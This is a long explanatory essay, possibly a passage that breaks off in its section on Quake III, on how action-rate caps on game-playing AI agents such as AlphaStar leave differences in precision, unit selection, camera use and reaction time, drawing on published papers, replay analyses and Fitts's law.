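# Precision, Attention and Parallel Control: What Speed Limits on Game-Playing AI Leave Unequal

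## What does a limit on action rate leave unrestricted?

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses actions in a game, in current research usually using a neural network trained over many matches. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which describes the state of play, and sends back an action, both through an interface. People play through a screen, a mouse and a keyboard, and some agents similarly receive an image and send mouse movements. Others use a raw interface, where they receive a list of units with the position and health of each, and command a unit by giving its identifier and a map coordinate.

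Real-time games continue whether or not a player acts, so speed matters in a way it doesn't in chess. Some earlier StarCraft programs executed tens of thousands of actions per minute, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues on DeepMind's agent AlphaStar. A fast person manages a few hundred. Designers who want to set an agent against people therefore tend to impose an action cap, a limit on how many actions the agent may take in a given period.

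How much a limit on action rate achieves depends on the game. In a typical Atari game, an old console game of the kind that became a standard test for learning agents, the player steers a single figure with a joystick and a button and can usually see the whole playing field. The player of a first-person shooter also controls one body but sees through its eyes, and much depends on how quickly and exactly the crosshair reaches a target. Real-time strategy games give the player more to do at once. In StarCraft II, the player gathers resources, constructs buildings, trains an army and tries to destroy everything the opponent has built. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), the paper that opened the game to learning agents, describes each player as controlling hundreds of units, which are individual soldiers, vehicles, workers or buildings. The player sees the map in detail only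 through a camera view, a movable window on part of it.

Players call the detailed control of individual units micro. A player with good micro pulls a wounded soldier out of range, or has ten soldiers fire on one enemy and then switch together to the next. Korzekwa (2019) explains in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that a player with the smaller army often wins battles by controlling it better. Micro is also where a computer's speed helps most.

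### Actions per minute

The usual measure of a player's speed is actions per minute, or APM. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues put most people between 30 and 300 APM. The rate rises roughly with skill, and professionals often spike above 500. They had their agents act once every eight game frames, or about 180 APM, which they thought reasonable for an intermediate player.

Those figures are less exact than they look. According to *Actions per Minute*, an entry in Liquipedia's StarCraft wiki, there is no standard way to count actions. The popular counting programs include selecting a unit, ordering it to move and recalling a group with a hotkey, but at least one leaves out clicks on the minimap, the small overview in the corner of the screen. Players also often click five times on the same spot, or flick between two groups of units without giving either an order. Effective APM is the rate after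 a program removes such repeated or empty commands. Which commands it should remove is debatable, since a player on a poor connection has good reason to send an order twice.

Agents show the same gap between APM and effective APM. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) report that TStarBot-X, a StarCraft II agent built at Tencent, averaged 232 APM and 196 effective APM in its matches against people.

### Why designers limit agents at all

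One reason to limit an agent's speed is to make the contest fair. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues point out that StarCraft's makers designed it around the physical limits of human players, so an agent without those limits is in a sense playing a different game. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) delayed its agent's decisions by 230 milliseconds on average to match the average reaction time of the game's professionals. Researchers disagree about what else fairness would require, and Canaan, Salge and colleagues, in *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), doubt that any match between a person and a machine can be completely fair.

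A researcher may care more about what the result measures than about the contest. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) wanted to compare how well people and machines process information, and machines that win through speed and precision spoil the comparison. Korzekwa argues that everyone already knew computers are fast, and that the interesting question is whether they make better decisions. On this view, a limit succeeds to the extent that it keeps dexterity from affecting the score.

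Other designers want behaviour that people could reproduce. A StarCraft player can learn from a new opening strategy but not from a manoeuvre that needs forty exact clicks in two seconds. Human-like limits also matter when the agent stands in for a person. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) trained an agent to share the controls of a simulated spacecraft with strangers. The agent practised with partners that had human delays and blunted perception so that it would learn to cope with real people. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that agents trained without such limits often move in ways that look disturbingly artificial, because they lack the jitter and fatigue of human hands.

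These aims can require different limits. A practice partner ought to have human lapses, while a researcher measuring judgement might be content to slow the agent down and leave the lapses out. Some people would rather not limit the agent at all. Canaan and colleagues cite an argument by Huang that AlphaStar's extraordinary unit control was welcome, because research meant for real-world problems should produce agents that find and use their own advantages. That is a sensible position about usefulness, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether the agent's judgement was better than its opponent's.

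### Average rate, bursts and delay

Speed limits take several forms, and each restricts something different. Under a cap on the average rate, say 240 actions in any one minute, an agent can idle for 50 seconds and use the whole allowance in the last ten. In practice, peak rates can be far above the average. Han and colleagues list AlphaStar, playing one of StarCraft II's three races, at an average of 259 actions a minute and a maximum of 1,192. A cap on bursts limits the count over a shorter window, such as 20 actions in any five seconds. But StarCraft II runs at 22.4 updates a second at its faster setting, so an agent able to act on every update could take all 20 actions in less than one second. A reaction delay restricts the time between an event and the agent's response. Firoiu and colleagues implemented the delay as a queue, so that the game executed each action a fixed number of steps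 after the agent chose it. With 15 frames of delay in a game that shows 60 frames a second, the agent reacts in about 250 milliseconds, like an average person. But the delay doesn't reduce the number of actions, and an agent that acts on every second frame still takes 1,800 a minute, each a quarter of a second late. Simmons and colleagues therefore imposed delay and rate limits separately. Their simulated partners needed on average 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what they saw and roughly 70 more to move, and had a further recovery period of 120 to 150 milliseconds between inputs.

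### What one action can contain

The rate limits above all count actions, so their meaning depends on what counts as one action. To send a selected unit across the map in StarCraft II, a person presses a key for "move", perhaps holds another key to queue the order behind earlier ones, and clicks on the destination. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues combined these three inputs into one action to make learning easier. This was a modest convenience, and the controls otherwise stayed close to a human's. The agent still had to select units before commanding them and to move its view.

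An AlphaStar action can specify more than an action made with the point-and-click controls in the 2017 paper, but an action cap would count each as one. A single AlphaStar action specifies what to do, which units should do it (any subset of those the agent owns), where they should do it, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues count about 10<sup>26</sup> possible choices at each step; the 2017 controls offered about 10<sup>8</sup>. Three successive choices among 10<sup>8</sup> options give 10<sup>24</sup> combinations, so by this crude measure one AlphaStar action can specify more than three of the earlier kind. Most of those combinations would be pointless in any real position, and the measure gives only an upper bound on what an action can specify, which the agent may not reach.

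Newer agents, which play ordinary video games through a simulated keyboard and mouse, raise the same difficulty. *GameWorld* (2026), a test suite for such agents, allows one action per step but counts a combination of keys pressed together as one action. In *GTAGym* (2026), a single response can move the mouse by an exact number of pixels and then hold down several keys at once, each for its own specified time of up to a second. One example in its documentation moves the mouse 120 pixels right and 30 up, which takes no game time, then holds one key for a second and another for a tenth of a second.

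An action cap does not restrict where an agent's actions land, exactly when they land, how many units it commands, or how easily it moves from one place to another.

A limit on action rate does not restrict accuracy. People aim by hand and sometimes miss, but an agent that outputs a coordinate or selects its target from a list cannot make that kind of error. Korzekwa notes that AlphaStar could neither misplace a mouse click nor hit the wrong key. The difference can be large in shooters. In a capture-the-flag game, the agents described in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) tagged opponents with 80% accuracy, compared with 48% for people.

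An agent can react as late as a person and still time its actions with perfect regularity, issuing each order in a series on the intended frame. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues concede that agent and human actions are hard to compare because a computer can precisely carry out a different action at every step.

The number of units that one action can command depends on the interface. In microRTS, a simplified strategy game for research, the engine lets a program give an order to every unit it owns at each tick. The learning interface described in *Action Guidance* (2020) allows an order to only one unit per tick, a simplification that its designers expected to handicap their agent against existing programs. Directing many units separately at the same moment is called parallel control, and Weber (2011), in *APM is not everything in StarCraft*, gave it as the reason programs could reach a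 far higher APM than people. If an interface lets one action carry orders for many units, a program keeps this advantage, but its APM no longer reflects it.

Moving between places takes a person actions as well as concentration. To deal with a raid on a distant base, a player has to shift the view there, select the defenders, command them, and then find the main army again. An agent that sees the whole map at once and can address any unit by its identifier only has to give the command. Many APM counters ignore camera movement, so a designer who caps an agent at a human APM figure taken from a replay with such a counter leaves out some of the work that the human was doing.

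### Counting actions and weighing them

Human actions differ from one another almost as much as they differ from an agent's. Korzekwa examined a ten-second stretch in which Serral, then the leading StarCraft II professional, took 100 actions, a rate of 600 APM. About a third of them came from holding down or repeatedly pressing a single key to turn larvae into soldiers. With the right keyboard settings, a held key can repeat more than 100 times a second, which a counter would record as over 6,000 APM. Korzekwa also played two matches against the game's built-in opponent, one normally and one with as many useless clicks as possible. The first averaged 50 APM and the second 130, but they went about equally well.

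Across 15 replays of professional matches, the fastest five-second bursts outside combat commonly reached 550 to 600 APM. In combat, where each click has to hit a small, moving target, peaks mostly fell between 200 and 350. Korzekwa judged by eye which moments counted as combat and warns that the sample of players may be skewed, so the exact boundaries are unreliable, but the gap between the two ranges is wide enough to hold despite these problems. A cap set at the overall human peak would let an agent fight at a speed that people reach only during easy, repetitive work outside combat.

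To see how the differences add up, suppose a human and an agent each get 20 actions in five seconds, or 240 APM.

| Invented example: five seconds of play | Human | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | 20 | 20 |
| Spent on moving the view and selecting units | 5 | 0 |
| Spent on repeats | 4 | 0 |
| Missed | 1 | 0 |
| Useful orders | 10 | 20 |

The cap treats both players the same, but the agent gets twice as much done. Effective APM captures only part of this difference. Removing the four repeats leaves the human with 16 actions, or 192 a minute, against the agent's 240. Effective APM still counts the five actions spent on looking and selecting, because they had a purpose, and the miss, because the game carried out the order even though it went to the wrong place.

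Real agents waste more actions than the one in this example. From the averages that Han and colleagues list, about 16% of TStarBot-X's actions and 19% of AlphaStar's were redundant by the game's own measure, which would leave an agent with 16 or 17 effective actions out of 20. The example also treats every useful order as equally valuable. If each of the agent's orders could send a different handful of soldiers to a different exact spot, while the human's ten went to whatever group the mouse had boxed in, a ratio of two to one would understate the agent's advantage. Halving the agent's allowance to ten actions in five seconds would equalise the useful orders in this fight, but the same cap would make the agent slower than the human in a quieter moment, when the human has no need to look elsewhere or select anything new.

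## What advantages did AlphaStar keep after its actions were limited?

DeepMind tried twice to limit AlphaStar to roughly human speed. The version that played two professionals in December 2018 had a loose action cap and could see the whole map at once. After players objected, the team tightened the cap, gave the agent a camera view and entered a new version in ordinary online matches in the summer of 2019. Replays of both versions are public, so outsiders can check the team's claims command by command.

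### The matches against TLO and MaNa

On 12 December 2018, AlphaStar beat the professional player Dario Wünsch (TLO) 5–0. A week later, after more training, it beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) by the same score. StarCraft II players choose one of three races, each with different units, and in all ten games both sides played Protoss on the same map. This suited MaNa, one of the ten or so strongest Protoss players, much better than TLO, who normally plays Zerg. DeepMind first announced the results in a broadcast on 24 January 2019, during which MaNa won another game, played live, against a prototype that had to move a camera around the map.

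AlphaStar's published speeds looked modest. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the agent averaged 277 APM in its matches, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took an average of 350 milliseconds between observation and action. The team concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, in micro as well as in strategy, rather than through click rate, reaction time or the raw interface. Five days later, it clarified that TLO's APM was so high because of rapid-fire hotkeys and key bindings that add units to saved groups or remove them, and that AlphaStar's effective APM had at times exceeded that of both players.

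Shamus (2019), in *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, called the agent remarkable and objected only to the claim that it had played under human-like restrictions. One reader of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft forum, proposed a different headline that gave the raw interface's record as 10–0 and the camera interface's as 0–1.

### When each player was fast

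Korzekwa used the replays to find when each player was fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar was slower both on average (180 APM to MaNa's 270) and in its fastest five seconds (495 to 615). But MaNa reached 615 early in the game by switching back and forth between the workers and the building that produces them, without giving either an order. AlphaStar reached 495 near the end, in the battle that probably won it the game. It steered its army into MaNa's base, picked off the most vulnerable defenders, used a special ability to lift others off the ground and disable them, and kept production going at home. Korzekwa saw no stray or repeated clicks during the battle.

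Human professionals mostly peaked at 200 to 350 APM in combat, far below 495. Some peaked higher, but those peaks tended to include bursts of production orders or repeated clicks, and Korzekwa could not say with confidence that anyone had passed 400 to 450 on combat orders alone. One player won a match with a combat peak of only 215. Against MaNa, AlphaStar went above 400 APM in combat 14 times for five seconds and above 500 six times, and its peak was not much below 500 in any of its wins.

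These measurements are rough. Korzekwa found the matches by asking Reddit users which professionals were exceptionally fast, and the software that produced the APM graphs could misplace events by a few seconds, a serious error when each bin covers only five. This could add easy production orders to a human's fight or leave out half of the fight, making the human figures too high or too low. Still, only a large error would close a gap of 150 APM, and choosing fast players should, if anything, have narrowed the gap. Korzekwa thinks AlphaStar probably won through speed. The measurements support the slightly weaker claim that its speed advantage was large enough to influence the match substantially.

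DeepMind based its case for better decisions on a comparison of two newly trained agents, one using the raw interface and one using the camera. Both passed 7,000 on the team's internal rating scale, which put them above MaNa and TLO. However, the ratings came from an internal league of agents, none of which had to aim with a hand. Such a comparison can show that using a camera weakens an agent only slightly against other agents, but not how much advantage 500 exact actions per minute give it over a person who can't produce them.

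The January defeat doesn't settle the matter either, because it has several possible explanations. Korzekwa considers that the agent may have handled the camera badly, it may have had too little training, and all the agents may have had flaws that MaNa only found in that game. The prototype was less willing than its predecessors to divide its army and worse at dealing with trouble on two sides of the map, which suggests the camera was a problem. But it also had only half the training of the agents that beat MaNa, and in DeepMind's league, agents with that little training lost 94% of their games against the longer-trained ones.

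### The second set of limits

In July 2019 DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's developer, announced that a new version of AlphaStar would play anonymously on the European ladder, the ranked online league, against people who had agreed to take part. Vinyals and colleagues describe how this version saw and controlled the game.

The agent still used a raw interface, but with a camera view added. At each step it received a list of up to 512 units and other objects, along with a coarse map and some totals, such as its stock of resources. It got detailed information about enemy units only inside the camera view, a rectangle measuring 32 by 20 in the game's distance units. For visible enemies outside the rectangle, it learned only the owner, the position and a display type, which marked, for instance, a building it had seen earlier but could no longer see. This resembles the minimap, where a person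 sees distant enemies as coloured dots. The agent still knew the health and orders of its own units wherever they were.

A command's target is either an object from the list or a point on a 256-by-256 grid covering the whole map. Some commands, such as placing a building, work only inside the camera view, and moving the camera takes a separate action. The agent can also queue a command behind earlier ones or repeat it.

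A monitoring layer between AlphaStar and the game lets through at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. Vinyals said in an interview for Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* that limits over longer windows also hold down the average. The cap exempts duplicate actions and allows the other 22 to be bunched together within the five seconds, and the game's own counter still recorded much higher peaks for the agent.

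The reaction delay has two parts. The network and the computation take about 110 milliseconds to turn an observation into an action. The agent also sets, with each action, how long it waits before it looks at the game again, which is 370 milliseconds on average and sometimes several seconds. If it looked every 370 milliseconds, it would notice a surprise after 185 milliseconds on average and respond after just under 300, which is close to human. But it can look more often once a fight has begun, which brings its reaction delay down towards 110 milliseconds, less than half of what an average person needs.

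Under these conditions the agent reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of players. Its ratings ranged from 5,835 with Zerg to 6,275 with Protoss, all below the 6,334 that the team calculated for TLO from 200 recent matches. Its predecessor had beaten TLO in all five of their matches in December. The tighter limits may not account for the whole drop in performance relative to TLO, because he was playing an unfamiliar race in December and the new agents faced more maps and opponents of every race.

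The average speeds in the ladder games depend on what one counts:

| Race | AlphaStar, APM | Humans, APM | AlphaStar, effective APM | Humans, effective APM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 183 | 174 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 187 | 165 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 211 | 205 |

AlphaStar had a lower APM than human players with every race, but a slightly higher effective APM. About a third of the human commands were redundant, compared with between 9% and 19% of AlphaStar's.

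Vinyals and colleagues stress that the agent's peaks were well below human ones. Even with Zerg, its fastest race, its effective APM stayed under 655 for 99.9% of the time, compared with 1,259 for humans. But the highest human peak was 4,166, which a person can reach only by holding down a key, and such peaks come from routine production. Staying below them does little to restrict the agent in a fight. Korzekwa's first look at the ladder replays offers better evidence that AlphaStar's speed in combat was limited. In games against accounts that players suspected of being AlphaStar, the peaks reached only about 380 APM and did not occur in combat. If Korzekwa again averaged over five seconds, shorter bursts would not show up. Even so, the second version seems to have fought at or near human speed, so the remaining dispute is about what each command could do rather than how many the agent gave.

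### Why the agent kept its list of units

A screen and a mouse would have removed many of the remaining differences. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the agent's main developers, helps explain why the team did not go that far. Choi, who worked closely on the interface, argues that changing how people interact with a game changes the game itself. Chess without a clock becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, while chess at a microsecond per move becomes a contest in writing fast programs. Choi therefore argues that an interface should be human-like, but also expressive enough to capture the game's complexity and suited to the way neural networks learn. These demands can conflict. Choi values fairness mainly as a sign that researchers are working on the right problem, so the interface can depart from human controls where that makes learning practical.

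The raw interface makes learning much easier. In *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, Liu (2021) trained a small agent to produce as many workers as possible in 4,500 game steps. With raw commands, it improved quickly within 100 games. When it had to move a camera and select units by clicking on the screen, it made little progress even over 300 games. DeepMind reported that a single AlphaStar agent had up to 200 years of play, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent couldn't learn human controls with far more practice. But it supports Liu's complaint that DeepMind solved an easier problem than the one it had set in 2017, when agents had to select units before commanding them.

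### Aim, selection and the reply from human training

In its post on AlphaStar's Grandmaster result, DeepMind's team wrote that the agent now had "the same kind of constraints that humans play under", but in the journal paper Vinyals and colleagues concede that it can aim at a point outside its camera view more accurately than a person, who has only the small minimap to click on. Inside the view it aims less accurately than a person, because it picks points on a grid whose squares are the same size across the whole map. In the interview, Vinyals put this precision at about half a medium-sized unit.

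The coarse grid applies only when the agent targets a point on the ground. When the agent attacks a unit, it picks that unit from the list, so the grid doesn't make its targeting less precise.

The agent can also command any set of its units, wherever they are on the map. A person must use control groups, which are sets of units saved earlier under a key, to command distant units without looking at them. The list also includes facts that people must remember or work out, such as the time until an enemy can fire again and which units are hidden beneath others.

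In the paper, the agent can select units anywhere and aim some commands at distant points. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that it can't act outside its view, but the paper's detailed specification is the better guide. He also said that the agent never receives information that a human camera could not in principle provide. He began to say that it might see certain things more precisely, then settled on "different", because it receives numbers where a person sees a picture. TLO suggested that in a fight between 32 units and 31, the agent might be able to tell that it has the larger force, but he considered such cases marginal and thought that people judge them well by intuition.

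Vinyals and colleagues reply that the agent does not seem to exploit its extra capabilities, because it learned from people. It first learned to imitate 971,000 human games. It then improved through reinforcement learning, by playing against other agents, with a penalty that discouraged it from straying far from what it had imitated. People seldom command scattered units in a single action, so an agent that copies them should seldom do so either.

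This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper cites a statement by TLO, who had by then joined the project and is one of the paper's authors. TLO found the agent's control excellent and precise but not superhuman, and noticed that it sometimes missed things when several happened at once. In the interview, he also recalled it blowing up its own units. These observations from a strong player are useful, and make it unlikely that the agent controlled everything perfectly. But the statement doesn't cover the capabilities in question, which are how the agent selected its units and how it aimed at distant points.

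The first version of AlphaStar is also evidence against the reply. It too learned from human games, which DeepMind gave as part of the reason for its moderate average APM. Yet in battle it issued bursts of nearly 500 exact commands a minute, which Korzekwa could not find in any human replay. A penalty for unusual behaviour only discourages it, and an agent trained to win will still behave unusually if doing so wins enough games to outweigh the penalty.

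Lowko, a Dutch streamer, reviewed the replay of a ladder game against a suspected AlphaStar account and found that the opponent had used no control groups, something Korzekwa had never known a high-level player to do. An agent that picks units from a list doesn't need control groups, so picking freely from the list was evidently how it normally commanded an army. The replay doesn't show how often the agent made a selection that a person couldn't have made in the same time. Someone could count such selections in the published replays, but neither Vinyals and colleagues nor Liu report a count.

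### What the camera and the cap cost

An ablation removes or weakens one feature of a system to measure its effect. Vinyals and colleagues ran ablations on the camera and the action cap, but not on free selection or exact targeting.

To test the effect of the camera, DeepMind played agents trained only by imitation, before any reinforcement learning, against the game's built-in "elite" bot. The agent with a camera view won 87% of its games, and the agent without one won 96%. The bot plays at about the level of a human in the third-lowest of the game's seven leagues. DeepMind's internal ratings from January suggest that a fully trained agent makes up most of the loss, at least against other agents. The experiment probably understates how much a complete camera limit would lower the win rate, because the agent could still follow and command its own units everywhere.

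To test the cap on actions, the team compared agents under limits from zero upwards. It rated each agent over 11,000 games against a fixed set of other agents, using the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the higher-rated one wins. To save time, the team trained these agents for a shorter period than the full system and had them play only Protoss against Protoss on one map.

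| Cap relative to AlphaStar's | Equivalent in five seconds | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 actions | 0 |
| 10% | about 2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5 or 6 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No cap | unlimited | 1,392 |

Halving the cap lowered the agent's rating by only four points. Even at a tenth of the cap, or about 26 actions a minute, it rated far above the elite bot, which scored 603. So against these opponents, DeepMind could have set a much stricter cap with little loss in performance.

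More surprisingly, doubling the cap lowered the rating by 129 points and removing it lowered the rating by 148. By the paper's formula, a 148-point gap means the agent with the normal cap would win about 59% of games against the one without a cap. A higher cap can't make the best possible play worse, because a player can leave the extra actions unused, so the loss must come from what the agent learned.

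Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a faster agent spends more of its training refining micro and less learning a variety of strategies. This might happen because an agent that discovers a well-executed attack wins with it straight away, and training reinforces whatever wins. Its training opponents are current and earlier copies of itself, which improve in the same way, so they might all come to favour one kind of battle. The agent would then have had little practice against test opponents that play differently, some of which were trained to follow particular strategies such as an early cannon rush. A cap on actions would make the perfect attack harder to carry out, so other strategies could start to win.

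TLO described a change of this kind to Rock Paper Shotgun. Before the restrictions, the agent often favoured a single type of unit and ended games with one perfectly executed attack. Its play became more diverse very soon after the restrictions were introduced. His account fits the explanation but does not confirm it, and Vinyals and colleagues offer the explanation only as a possibility. An uncapped agent might catch up with longer training. The 11,000 games make each agent's rating precise, but a second training run under the same cap could have turned out differently.

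Despite this result, speed could still help against people, because the test opponents were agents with the same exact control and could respond with equally fast micro. In a separate test, the team played the imitation-trained agent against itself under various caps and found that the chosen cap did not affect performance. This is unsurprising, since an agent that copies people rarely attempts more than 22 different actions in five seconds.

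### Counting what was left

Liu studied the 90 published replays of AlphaStar's final ladder version. In the Protoss games, AlphaStar averaged 182 effective APM and its human opponents averaged 154, although the humans had the higher APM. Four minutes into one game, the human's APM was 461 and AlphaStar's was 221, but the human's effective APM was 48 while AlphaStar's was still 221.

Liu then tried to exclude camera movements, which made up about half of the humans' operations and a third of the agent's. Many people scroll by moving the mouse to the edge of the screen, and each scroll counts as an operation, while the agent always jumps straight to the new place. Liu multiplied each side's effective APM by the share of its operations that were not camera movements. This gave AlphaStar 124 useful actions a minute and the humans 78, a 58% advantage for AlphaStar.

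That figure is probably too high. The multiplication is valid only if the game's effective APM includes camera movements, and Liu's totals suggest that it mostly leaves them out. The humans performed 80% more operations per game than the agent when camera movements were counted and 37% more when they weren't, but their APM was only 24% higher. If effective APM already excludes camera movements, Liu has subtracted them twice, and the agent's advantage shrinks to 18%, the difference between 154 and 182.

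An 18% lead in useful commands would not be overwhelming by itself, but Liu's examples suggest that AlphaStar also gave commands that a person would struggle to carry out. In one game, a pack of Zerglings, which are small, fast attackers, ran in among AlphaStar's workers. A sensible human would have pulled the workers out. AlphaStar fought back with them, withdrawing the injured ones, and lost none. The units overlapped on the screen, so a person would have had trouble clicking on the right worker and would have had to drag the mouse back and forth for every order.

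Liu also argues that AlphaStar could choose a risky defence in this game because its exact control made the defence safe. The same choice would have been a blunder for a person with ordinary control. Exact control thus changes which decisions are good. This complicates the argument over faster clicks and better decisions, because one can't simply credit an agent's plans to its judgement and its execution to its interface.

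The agent's judgement could be poor where exact control didn't help. In one replay, its army walked back and forth for minutes under fire from invisible enemies, and it never built the detector needed to see them. In another, it lost a race to destroy the other side's buildings despite having a population of 135 against 38. Korzekwa noticed similar lapses in the games against suspected AlphaStar accounts, such as the agent trapping itself in its base with its own buildings. Liu believes that many of its wins came from accumulating small advantages in combat. We can't tell how many from a collection of blunders, and professionals blunder too. But the agent ranked above 99.8% of players despite these basic gaps, so its control probably accounted for part of its success.

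Liu concludes that designers can't match an agent's dexterity exactly to a human's and should instead make the agent less dexterous, with a lower cap on effective actions per minute and a deliberate error rate of 5% or more. If the agent still won, superior dexterity could hardly be the reason.

### SCC, a later agent

SCC, a StarCraft II agent that beat professionals in June 2020, played under less strict conditions and appears to have been considerably faster than AlphaStar. By Liu's account, it used the raw interface and averaged between 250 and 400 APM. Liu converts the middle of that range to about 295 effective APM by assuming that SCC wasted the same share of its actions as AlphaStar. That assumption may be wrong, but even 250 APM would come to about 228 effective APM on the same basis. Liu found no mention of a camera in the SCC paper and infers from videos that the agent played without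 one. If so, SCC could use all its actions to control its units, while its opponents had to use some of theirs to move the camera.

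## How much is exact aim worth?

Liu's suggestion of giving an agent a fixed error rate is simple, but people miss more when they hurry or when the target is small or far away. Psychologists have measured this trade-off between speed and accuracy since the 1950s, and their results give a rough idea of what an agent gains from exact coordinates. Researchers have also tested, in a shooter and a fighting game, how much of that gain turns into wins.

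### Fitts's law

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts had 16 people tap back and forth between two plates with a stylus as quickly as they could. *Fitts' Law* (MacKenzie, 2018) reprints the results. When the plates were two inches wide and touching, a tap took 180 milliseconds on average and almost none missed. When the plates were a quarter of an inch wide, with their centres still two inches apart, a tap took 392 milliseconds. With the same narrow plates 16 inches apart, it took 731. The miss rate stayed below 4% throughout, so people had slowed down to stay accurate.

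Fitts's law predicts how long such a movement takes. In the form that Soukoreff and MacKenzie (2004), in *Towards a Standard for Pointing Device Evaluation*, recommend, it is

*MT* = *a* + *b* log<sub>2</sub>(*D*/*W* + 1)

Here *MT* is the movement time, *D* the distance to the target and *W* the target's width. Researchers find the constants *a* and *b* by fitting the equation to measured movements with a particular device. The logarithm is the index of difficulty, in bits. It depends only on the ratio of distance to width, so a target twice as far away and twice as wide takes the same time to hit. When the target is small compared with the distance, halving its width adds nearly one bit to the index and about *b* seconds to the movement. Soukoreff and MacKenzie note that no satisfactory theory of how the brain and muscles control movement explains the law. Researchers rely on it because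 it fits the data well.

The bits come from information theory. Fitts treated a movement as a message sent through a noisy channel, with the distance as the signal and the width of the target as the noise. People's clicks scatter around the centre of a target in roughly a normal distribution, which contains as much uncertainty as an even scatter across a strip 4.133 standard deviations wide. To account for misses, researchers therefore take 4.133 standard deviations of the actual clicks as the effective target width. This equals the real width when 4% of clicks miss, and is larger when more miss, because the person has in effect aimed at a bigger target. A prediction from Fitts's law therefore assumes that people miss about 4% of the time, which is close to Liu's 5%, but it also assumes that they have as long as they need for each movement.

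Throughput is a movement's difficulty divided by the time it took, so it combines speed and accuracy in one score. MacKenzie puts the mouse at 3.7 to 4.9 bits a second, touchscreens at about 7, and lip-controlled devices at about 1. The mouse figures describe general computer use, and a StarCraft professional presumably does better.

An agent that outputs coordinates doesn't have to trade speed for accuracy. It can choose a point inside a target five pixels wide as quickly as one inside a target 500 pixels wide, so its *b* in Fitts's law is zero. Adding a reaction delay doesn't change this, because movement time excludes reaction time. An agent with a delay of 250 milliseconds starts to respond when a person would, but it doesn't then spend time moving a pointer to the target.

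Fitts's law also provides a rough check on Korzekwa's finding that AlphaStar fought faster than people can. At its peak of 495 APM, AlphaStar acted every 121 milliseconds. A person with a throughput of 4.3 bits a second, the middle of the range for a mouse, could complete about half a bit of aiming in that time, enough to move the pointer less than half the target's width. The comparison is loose, since StarCraft players also use keys, which need no aiming. Soukoreff and MacKenzie also warn against applying a fitted model to movements easier than those used to fit it. But even in Fitts's easiest condition, with wide plates and no pointer to steer, people made only 333 taps a minute.

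### Six hits in a row

Suppose a soldier is 20 pixels wide on the screen, and a player's clicks scatter around its centre with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The soldier's edges are then one standard deviation from the centre, so about 68% of the clicks hit. If a manoeuvre needs six hits in a row, and one click's error doesn't affect the next, the player completes it about 10% of the time. An agent with exact aim, clicking at the same rate, completes it every time.

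This example includes only horizontal errors. If the soldier is also 20 pixels high and the clicks scatter just as much vertically, the chance of a single hit falls to 47% and the chance of six in a row to 1%.

The player can improve these odds by slowing down. A spread of 10 pixels corresponds to an effective width of 41 pixels, so the player has been moving at a pace suited to a target twice as wide as the soldier. The table shows how much time greater accuracy would take, counting only horizontal errors and assuming a throughput of 4.3 bits a second and 400 pixels between targets.

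| Standard deviation of clicks | Chance of one hit | Chance of six in a row | Time per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 68% | 10% | 0.79 seconds |
| 5 pixels | 95% | 76% | 1.01 seconds |
| 2.5 pixels | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.24 seconds |
| Exact agent | 100% | 100% | as short as the cap allows |

Each halving of the spread adds a little under a quarter of a second per click. To raise the chance of six hits from 10% to 76%, the player needs about 6.1 seconds for the series instead of 4.8. The figure for a spread of 2.5 pixels is the least certain, because the law predicts less well when people concentrate too much on accuracy, as MacKenzie warns.

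How much the agent gains from exact aim depends on what happens after a miss. If the player can click again, six hits take just under nine clicks on average, while the agent needs only six, about a third fewer. A designer could cancel that advantage by lowering the agent's action cap by a third. But if one miss ruins the manoeuvre, the agent succeeds ten times as often, and a lower cap doesn't reduce that advantage as long as the agent still has time for six clicks. Exact aim therefore helps little when a player is placing a building, but it helps a lot in a fight like AlphaStar's defence against the Zerglings, where each misplaced click could have led to the loss of a worker.

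People aim less accurately when they move faster, but the rounding error from AlphaStar's target grid is the same at any speed. Making the aim coarser therefore doesn't make it humanlike. To reproduce the human trade-off, an interface would have to add more error to faster movements.

### Accuracy in Quake III

DeepMind tested the value of accuracy in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter from 1999. In its capture-the-flag mode, each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. A player who hits, or "tags", an opponent sends them back to base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* describes a tournament in which 40 people experienced in first-person games played with and against DeepMind's agents. On average, teams of two people captured 16 fewer flags per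 game than teams of two agents.

The agents had some disadvantages in vision and control. They saw an image of 84 by 84 pixels and chose an action 15 times a second, while the human players had a sharper picture that refreshed 60 times a second. An agent could turn to either side by only two fixed amounts and tilt its view by only one, so it could not make the fine adjustments that a mouse allows. This may be why only 0.5% of the agents' tags hit opponents more than five map units away, compared with 17% of the human players' tags.

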